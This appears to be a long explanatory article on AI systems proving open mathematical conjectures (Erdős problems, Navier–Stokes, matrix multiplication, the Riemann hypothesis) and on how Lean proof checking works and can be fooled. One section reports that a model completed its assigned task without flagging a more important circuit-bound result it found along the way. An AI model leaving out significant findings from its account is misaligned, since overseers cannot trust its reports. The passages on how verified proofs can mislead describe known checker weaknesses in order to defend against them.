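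The wording of the request also seems to matter. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for more than half a century, after OpenAI told it not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. In a later prompt, quoted in part in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI told the model that even if a problem was "open", "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Such instructions presumably help because most writing about an open problem explains why it is hard, and a model trained on that writing may do the same.

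Developers can also run many attempts in parallel. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success, and three hundred have about a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, though, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Giving the copies different hints or different versions of the problem helps make their attempts more varied.

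The next difficulty is picking out the correct proof. Developers can use more copies of the model as critics to look for errors. If, to use made-up numbers again, one proof in a hundred is correct and a critic accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, it will accept on average 0.9 correct proofs and about 5 wrong ones. If a second critic is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, a proof that both accept is correct about three times in four. A critic with the same blind spot as the prover will miss the errors that result from it, however often it reads the proof.

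Language models were still unreliable at criticising proofs at the start of 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems set by experts. After specialists commented, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but one it had been confident in turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

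Agents are copies of a model that can run code, use other tools and act over many steps. If they exchange messages, they can build on each other's proofs of intermediate results, which they could not do if they worked separately, but they can also build on each other's errors. A researcher can personally supervise a small group of agents. According to Scientific American, Ragavan had failed a couple of years earlier to solve a problem about encrypted messages that nobody can copy. He returned to it with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which coordinates four agents in parallel, and directed the system closely.

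A proof assistant such as Lean gives more dependable feedback. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) describes the usual cycle. The assistant tracks what remains to be proved, the model proposes a command that should simplify it, and the assistant either carries out the command or returns an error. The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks whether the completed proof is valid. In several of the cases below, however, the model first found an argument in prose, and people or models later translated it into Lean.

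### A different first step

In April 2026, Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt about an Erdős problem on primitive sets, and the model returned a proof. A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no member divides another, as with the primes. Erdős showed in 1935 that the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of a primitive set never exceeds a fixed bound. He and two colleagues later conjectured that if every member is larger than a number x, the sum is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows.

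The standard first step, which goes back to Erdős's own paper, is to replace each member a with its multiples ab in which b has no prime factor smaller than the largest prime factor of a. For a primitive set, these sets of multiples never overlap, so their shares of all whole numbers add up to at most 1. But converting the shares back into 1/(a log a) loses a constant factor, so the bound for large members is about 1.78 instead of 1. Refinements lowered this bound without reaching 1.

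GPT-5.4 Pro began instead with the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool in the study of primes. Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The values of Λ(q) for all the divisors q of a number n add up to log n. For n = 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2 + log 3 + log 2, which is log 12. The fractions Λ(q)/log n therefore add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities.

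The argument is easiest to follow as a random walk. The walk starts from a very large number and repeatedly divides the current number n by a prime power q, chosen with probability Λ(q)/log n. Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. With a suitable choice of starting numbers, the probability of visiting a large number a is almost exactly 1/(a log a). Visits to different members of the set are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, which gives the conjectured bound apart from the small error.

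Number theorists knew every ingredient of this argument, but those who had worked on the problem had started the way Erdős did. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture about primitive sets in 2022, and Terence Tao then rewrote the model's proof.

### More unit distances than a grid allows

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved another Erdős conjecture, this one about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Five points can have at most seven such pairs, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains, but the exact maximum soon becomes too complicated to find as n increases. Mathematicians therefore ask how fast it grows with n.

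A square grid of n points with unit spacing has nearly 2n pairs at distance 1. A finer grid can have more. If neighbouring points are one fifth of a unit apart, a point well inside the grid has twelve others at distance 1. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Other spacings give even more partners, depending on how many ways a certain number can be written as a sum of two squares. With the best spacing, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n) for some fixed positive c. *A Discovery by Accident?*, by vzocca, explains this formula. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as n grows.

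Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does substantially better than the grid, meaning that the maximum number of pairs is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) goes to zero as n grows. Refuting this requires a fixed δ > 0 and arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, so a single arrangement that beats the grid is not enough.

The model did so with tools from algebraic number theory. Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The number of ways to write a number as a sum of two squares depends on how it factorises in this system. The new construction takes its points from a sequence of larger number systems of the same type. Roughly, as the systems grow, both the number of points, n, and the number of unit-distance partners each point has increase exponentially. The number of partners is therefore a fixed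 power of n, whereas in the grid it eventually falls below every fixed positive power of n.

Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician, soon improved the argument, and TensorFeed gives his value of δ as 0.014. ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians* reports that his construction produces an improvement only from around 10^2,000,000 points. At that size, log log n is still only about 15, so the grid's correction term has barely shrunk. The result changes what mathematicians know about growth rates, but the improved patterns have far too many points to draw.

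OpenAI had learned from the episode of October 2025, and nine mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the proof. Bloom told The Indian Express that he had ranked the problem among his ten favourites and, "like most people", had expected a proof of the conjecture (*AI solved an 80-year-old maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*). The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

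People contributed little during the search. Researchers gave the model the conjecture "and walked away", according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*.

The proof's originality is a matter of judgement. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The methods were known, although nobody seems to have applied them to this problem. In Boden's terms, the model combined familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. An article from the Mathematical Association of America attributes the success to the model assuming that Erdős was wrong and pushing known methods until it found a counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto thinks AI systems can work for longer than mathematicians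 in difficult territory "without getting overwhelmed". These explanations also fit the primitive-sets proof, since in both cases human experts had the tools but were trying other approaches.

Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to settle another old question of Erdős's, the sum-product conjecture. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom said people try a bit harder once they know something might be possible.

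### Ten thousand agents on one problem

By the start of August, OpenAI had released ten more results, this time from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. In September it announced a much more expensive result. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to solve one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure and ν its viscosity (its resistance to flowing), then the outside force f on a fluid of constant density is

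f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u.

Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without bound in finite time. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion, so it might always prevent this.

Proving any one of four statements, A to D, would settle the official problem. A and B state that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while C and D state that a fluid under a smooth force can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. In its claimed proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force creates a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches out long and thin, and speeds up without limit while its total energy remains finite.

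With an outside force, one can in principle choose a flow, then use the equation to calculate the force it needs. It is hard to choose a flow that blows up while that force stays smooth, because the terms on the right-hand side have to become enormous and still cancel almost exactly. The construction meets the terms of the prize, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

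According to OpenAI, the company heard rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and on 1 September it set groups of agents to work on all the remaining ones and on some easier questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For example, some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite.

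The breakthrough came on an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly a hundred agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. After a while, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Staff also replaced the model with a further-trained version during the run.

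The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once. They reached the solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). Divided equally among 10,000 agents, this would be 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, roughly the length of a hundred long novels.

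OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The tokens used for Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that.

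The arrangement resembles AlphaEvolve's islands, except that people and Codex, rather than an automatic score, judged which ideas were promising.

Besides stating the problem, OpenAI's staff noticed that the Euler result offered a way to approach it, moved the agents and decided when groups should share their findings. OpenAI says they did not supply the mathematical argument, but Scientific American reports that its method is similar to one that two other mathematicians were using, which led to a dispute. OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a smaller or less closely managed group, so it doesn't show whether the problem needed 10,000 agents.

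### Seven hundred manuscripts in a day

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in a public repository, sorted into 372 "families". The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, a counterexample to Hadwiger's conjecture about colouring networks, and a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis implies that the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, is never zero at complex numbers with real part above 1/2. The claimed result covers only real parts above 7/8.

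These results apparently took far less effort than the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI says that the average one needed about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating the claims about single agents as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI did not publish the full prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its outside advisory group had asked for both.

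OpenAI made the first corrections within a day. On 7 October, it removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others to repair arguments or clarify conditions, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports. About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean then. The withdrawn papers belonged to a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi, who argues that mathematicians would have found many more errors if the model's own checking were poor. The three withdrawals are some evidence for this, but they do not give an error rate, because the number of errors found also depends on how many manuscripts people have read closely, and some run to nearly 200 pages.

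In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for new methods in 38 of the most prominent families. The study lists formal proofs of the main result for 19 of them and is cautious about novelty. Xie repeatedly found established methods applied in new settings, an approach the unit distance proof also takes, and known ideas rediscovered without citation. Experts told Scientific American that two of OpenAI's August results also rediscovered known ideas without citing them. Xie relied on AI readings of the manuscripts and did not recompile any of the Lean proofs, so the survey is useful as a guide to the release but not as verification of its results.

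Xie also tested whether one of the methods is useful elsewhere. One manuscript contains a lemma that helps show certain circuits with three layers of gates must be large. Xie claims to have extended the result to circuits with any fixed number of layers, though the full proof is to appear in a separate paper.

### Matrix multiplication again

Outsiders have examined one result in the release unusually closely, OpenAI's claim that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 2.25. The improvement was about 750 times as large as the one AlphaEvolve had helped to make in August, and the proof uses a new method based on multiplying polynomials (expressions such as 1 + 3x + 2x²).

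OpenAI's argument proves that a method with this exponent exists but does not construct one. It uses Volker Strassen's theory for measuring how hard multiplication problems are at very large scales. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave an explicit construction, a recursive block scheme like AlphaEvolve's with 48 multiplications. The new scheme uses v × v blocks and r products, and log_v r can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4.

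In November, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) published *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, an exposition that replaces part of OpenAI's argument with a different tool. Their version holds in every number system where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide, whereas OpenAI proved the bound for complex numbers. There is good reason to believe a result that several groups can rebuild with different tools, and the new versions also show which parts of the original argument are essential. So far nobody has found a case where the method is faster in practice.

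Other unreviewed results already depend on this one. On 26 October, OpenAI released a claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Hundreds of papers build on the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

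According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Lean proof confirms an algorithm slightly slower than the one in the paper but still fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. The two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are organising an independent review.

Anthropic also has a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and its running time depends on how quickly one can multiply matrices. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) therefore calculates the running time with OpenAI's bounds, with slightly stronger ones from two independent preprints, and with older, peer-reviewed bounds. Readers could use the figures based on the older bounds if the new ones turned out to be wrong.

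### How often do these systems succeed?

The model's success rate can't be calculated from the 372 families and the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI says it gave the model. A family can contain several results, so dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives 9%, doesn't give the share of problems solved. OpenAI also published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The true rate would be higher if the model solved other problems that the company left out as minor, and lower if the proofs without a Lean version contain errors. The rate also depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were.

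The earlier announcements gave even less information. OpenAI put the cost of finding the August solutions at roughly $2,000, which Simon Willison (2026) took to mean less than $2,000 per problem. He noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged the model had failed on other major problems.

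Measuring a success rate properly requires fixing the list of problems and the budget before the attempts begin. The research organisation Epoch AI has built such a test, FrontierMath Erdős, in which models get a fixed budget to solve open Erdős problems and must submit formal proofs, which Lean checks. The fixed list and budget prevent a company from reporting only its successes.

But the test probably underestimates how often models can find a proof, because a model with a limited budget could find one and still score nothing if it couldn't formalise it. Epoch describes formalising a breakthrough as "essentially an entirely separate project". The unit distance proof was 18 pages long in ordinary prose, while the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the argument relies on a deep theorem that nobody had formalised.

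### A theorem that nobody had asked for

On 24 November, OpenAI published another paper on matrix multiplication. It claims that 9/4 is also the lower limit on the exponent. More exactly, it claims that any circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. New Scientist reported on 4 December that outside researchers had found something in the paper that might matter more. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) relays the story.

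The additional result concerns element distinctness, the task of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. It gives a lower bound on how many gates a Boolean circuit needs for this task. Boolean circuits are networks of simple logic gates like those on a chip. A short counting argument shows that most tasks need enormous circuits, because there are far more possible tasks than small circuits. But for specific tasks like this one, nobody had proved that the number of gates must grow faster than in proportion to the input length n. Ryan Williams of MIT said the problem had essentially been a black hole for research since the early 1970s.

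The new bound is n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. This is only slightly more than n, and it could not be much larger, since one can solve the task efficiently by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. The result matters for its method. One way to show that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but not fast to find, is to prove that such a problem needs circuits larger than any fixed power of n. Until now, researchers could not prove a bound larger than a constant multiple of n. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir said the chance of someone settling whether P and NP differ might have been 1% the day before and was perhaps 5% now.

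Nobody had asked the model for a circuit bound, and OpenAI did not announce one. Zamir didn't know whether anyone at the company had reviewed the paper before publication, and OpenAI did not answer New Scientist's questions. He concluded that a model can complete its task without reporting a more important discovery made along the way. However, Infobae reports that the paper's abstract mentions the connection with element distinctness, so any specialist who read it could have seen the link. The manuscript was long and confusing, and was one of hundreds that OpenAI was publishing.

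The circuit bound is also less certain than the theorem about matrices. Infobae reports that the matrix result has a Lean proof and that the circuit bound needs only a little more mathematics, which Zamir is sure is correct. Fakti.bg describes the bound as a step toward the matrix result and reports that the Lean proof covers only part of the paper. According to both outlets, nobody has fully verified the bound. A separate preprint of 4 December states the bound as a theorem in its own right, but reviewers have not yet examined that preprint either.

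### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic has used its models to look for flaws in cryptographic methods, which protect data by making certain calculations impractical. In July 2026 it reported weaknesses that Claude Mythos Preview had found using $100,000 worth of tokens. Willison notes that Anthropic prompted the model to leave the "low hanging fruit" and do proper research. The company announced further findings around the end of November.

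The type of attack determines what outsiders can check. If a method recovers secret keys on ordinary computers, anyone can test it by encrypting something with a fresh key and seeing whether the method recovers that key. Like the factors of 8051, the recovered key is a certificate.

Many important attacks on ciphers are only theoretical. An attack might reduce the work of breaking a cipher from 2^128 steps to 2^100, which would still take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second. Since nobody can run such an attack in full, specialists have to follow the argument and try the attack on a weakened version of the cipher. If a company withholds the details while others repair their software, outsiders have to take its word for the finding until it publishes the details.

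## Checking a proof that nobody has read

People who can't follow a mathematical argument usually have to trust someone who can. That wasn't possible when Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, because no person had read all of it. Mathematicians relied instead on Lean and on several further checks meant to catch what a single run of Lean might miss.

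### Statements as types

Most programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and pieces of text, and reject a program that uses text where a number belongs. Lean does the same with mathematics. Each mathematical statement is a type, and its proofs are the objects, or "terms", of that type. Proving a statement means building a term of its type, and Lean checks the proof by confirming that the term has that type.

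A proof of "P and Q" is a pair of proofs, one of P and one of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that something is true of every whole number is a function that takes any whole number n and returns a proof that it is true of n.

Here is a complete theorem with its proof. It states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

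```
theorem swap_parts (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement. P and Q are any two propositions, h is an assumed proof of "P and Q", and "Q and P" is the claim. The second line is the proof, which pairs the second half of h, a proof of Q, with the first half, a proof of P, in that order. Swapping the halves would make Lean report an error, because the first item would have type P where the claim needs type Q.

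Longer proofs would be very tedious to write like this, so a person or language model gives Lean commands, called tactics, and Lean builds the term from them. It is acceptable for the tactics to be complicated or even faulty, because the kernel checks the finished term again. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms.

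Proofs also need starting assumptions, called axioms. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists Lean's three standard axioms by their names in the code. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat different descriptions as one object, as they do with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks a member of any collection that isn't empty, even if nobody can say which member it is. Most mathematicians use all three ideas without thinking about it.

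### How a checked proof can still mislead

The most common danger is that the proof is of the wrong statement. As the Lean community warns, anyone can write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even though it means something else. Lean's syntax also lets a file redefine the whole numbers or the basic operations on them, so a theorem that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem might be trivial.

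An author can also add a new axiom, including a false one, or skip a proof with `sorry`. Both are easy to detect because the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a skipped proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

Bugs in the kernel are rarer and harder to find. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar produced a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a simple game with whole numbers: halve the number if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Mathematicians believe that every starting number eventually leads to 1, but nobody has proved it. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did nanoda, a separately written checker, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

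The disproof was wrong. Lean's kernel had skipped part of its check on certain data types defined in terms of themselves. Kumar filled the unchecked spot with an expression that also exploited a different bug in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the kernel bug could have let through a proof of any theorem at all. Lean's developers fixed it on 28 July. Machine Logic points out that many other proof assistants have had such bugs too.

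A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and a malicious one that runs in the same process as the kernel can interfere with the checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel bug that could be exploited only with such a program, but adds that programs in that position already had more direct ways of getting a bad proof accepted. The usual defence is to export the finished proof as plain data and check it in a separate program. Some kernel bugs can still affect the exported proof, so The Lean Language Reference also recommends using outside checkers.

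Faults outside the kernel can also make an invalid proof look checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few nonsensical lines beside the blue tick marks that normally indicate a checked proof. The security firm had exploited a fault in a low-level function for cutting up text.

The last possibility is that Lean's logic contradicts itself. Even a kernel with no bugs would then accept proofs of false statements, and comparing it with other kernels would not reveal the problem, because they all apply the same rules.

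### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

The zeta function starts as an infinite sum. For any number s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler found that the zeta function equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. Each factor is the sum 1 + 1/p^s + 1/p^(2s) + …, and multiplying these sums produces the term 1/n^s exactly once for each positive whole number n, because n can be written as a product of primes in only one way. Information about the zeta function is therefore also information about primes.

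Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros because they are easy to find. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly 1/2. Computers have confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

The positions of the zeros determine how irregular the primes can be. Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. For one million, it gives about 78,627, while the true number is 78,498, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. If the hypothesis is true, the error never exceeds a fixed multiple of √x × log x. A zero with real part 0.9 would cause errors that sometimes grow roughly like x^0.9. When x is a trillion, √x is a million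 and x^0.9 is about 63 billion.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about a larger family of functions. The version in Alpöge's proof covers Dirichlet L-functions, which multiply the terms of the zeta sum by a repeating pattern of coefficients. One of the simplest is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. Mathematicians use it to compare how many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 with how many leave a remainder of 3.

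### From October to mid-November

In August, Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a smaller result about the zeta function. Two mathematicians at the company, including Alpöge, examined that result.

His four-page note on the new proof includes a timeline. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of serious work in the timeline to 6 October, when they tried to adapt existing methods. By 20 October, Alpöge and Claude were trying several approaches, including studying the distribution of primes. On 15 November, they made the breakthrough by combining several techniques. The last entry, for 16 November, is just "GRH", according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

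Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement, in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions an equation can have by constructing a nonzero polynomial that has each solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repetitions, so if each of N solutions is a root m times, N is at most d/m. One can show that a root is repeated by showing that the polynomial's derivatives are also zero there. This step fails for whole numbers because they have no derivatives in the ordinary sense.

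According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he found that a chain of theta lifts could replace the derivatives, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Theta lifts are transformations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. IBTimes UK reports that Claude suggested a length of √X, where X is a quantity in the argument.

Alpöge says that he chose the direction and that Claude contributed important ideas for combining known methods, especially near the end, when it "far outpaced" him. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". His account is plausible, but he works for the company that makes Claude, and a Lean check cannot show who had which idea.

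Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the result, because the company was about to make its stock market debut. Alpöge put the note on his website on 20 November, the day after the debut. He called the timing "horrible" and rejected a cynical reading of it.

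The news spread through a short post on X by Scott Armstrong, a mathematical physicist at the Sorbonne. He had heard about the paper from Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who works with Alpöge. Armstrong called Buckmaster to ask whether there was a Lean verification and posted only after hearing that there was, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 Lean files. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Alpöge had also mentioned an ordinary-language draft of more than 250,000 pages but later said this figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

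### Four criteria and the tools that tested them

On 21 November, the people who develop and use Lean and its library Mathlib jointly stated that the proof was correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria from a 12 November post on the Xena Project blog. The post appeared eight days before the release, so nobody chose the criteria to suit this proof.

**The statement must be correct.** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined carefully. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that produced it, along with the formal theory of the functions involved. Written out, the statement amounts to this:

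```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function an arbitrary value at 1, the only point where mathematicians leave it undefined.

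A reader also has to confirm that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function by following its definition back through Mathlib. This takes some expertise, but far less work than reading the proof.

**The library must compile.** When Lean compiles a file, it processes every definition and proof and reports any errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first outsider to compile the whole library, shortly before noon on the day of the release. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University followed a few hours later. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland's records also include a rebuild on a machine with no network connection. It reproduced the export of more than 61.5 billion bytes exactly, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports.

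The rebuild makes it very unlikely that the machine or the internet connection affected what the checkers received. It doesn't show that the proof is valid, since everyone could have compiled the same flawed code.

**The code must prove the right statement.** Members of the community wrote a short file that contains the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, so Alpöge's library could not alter any definitions in it. They then compared this statement with the theorem in the library.

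One of the two tools they used was comparator, which Lean's developers launched in June 2026. According to Lean FRO's *About*, it runs in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof to check it again independently. The other was the comparison function of a separate checker, con-leche. Both checks showed that the library proves exactly Mathlib's statement. This rules out the possibility that a symbol redefined somewhere in the 175,187 files changes the theorem's meaning, without anyone having to search for one.

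**The proof must be valid.** Several checkers examined the exported proof, including Lean's own kernel and programs that other people wrote in different programming languages. The export was plain data, so no malicious code in the original files could run during the checks.

Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, published detailed results. Sutherland's figures in the table come from HeadTopics, and Rubinstein's come from his own page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

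| Checker | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Rubinstein | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Sutherland | Accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes |
| nanoda | Rubinstein | Accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results depend on |
| con-leche | Sutherland | Accepted the exported proof in a little over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Sutherland | Accepted all 175,187 files |

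Five files initially failed in lean4lean because they reached a limit on the number of calculation steps. They passed after Sutherland raised the limit.

Both mathematicians also listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only Lean's standard three, so no step assumed the Riemann hypothesis or skipped a proof. Rubinstein searched all the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and he published his scripts so that others could repeat the work. A much shorter version of the proof appeared on 25 November and later passed his checks too.

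A separate concern is that Lean's logic might contradict itself. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistency in set theory would affect nearly all of modern mathematics, not only Alpöge's proof.

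### What exactly was certified

The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann hypothesis, which concerns only the zeta function. Sutherland and Rubinstein checked five theorems, which also include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The checkers are equally reliable for both hypotheses, but the communities' assurance about the wording does not cover the generalised version, so readers need to examine the formal statements themselves. Rubinstein reproduces all five and explains why they express the two hypotheses as mathematicians understand them.

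The checks cover only the Lean code, not the four-page note in which Alpöge describes his method. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the note contains "nonsensical statements". This could be true even though the proof is correct.

In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the argument in its paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The paper may therefore not explain why the Lean proof works.

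### A human manuscript on the same day

A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, published a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo. It contains a proposed proof of an even more general version of the hypothesis, for Hecke L-functions, a family that includes the Dirichlet L-functions. Vakil wrote that the work was "all human, with no AI".

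Masullo began looking for a proof nearly 12 years earlier, in the first year of his doctorate at Stanford, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading drafts for months. They had planned to spend another year improving the text and to show it to more specialists before announcing anything. Conrad told The Washington Post that Alpöge's announcement left them with a difficult choice. He feared that if they kept quiet, people would conclude that human creativity needed AI.

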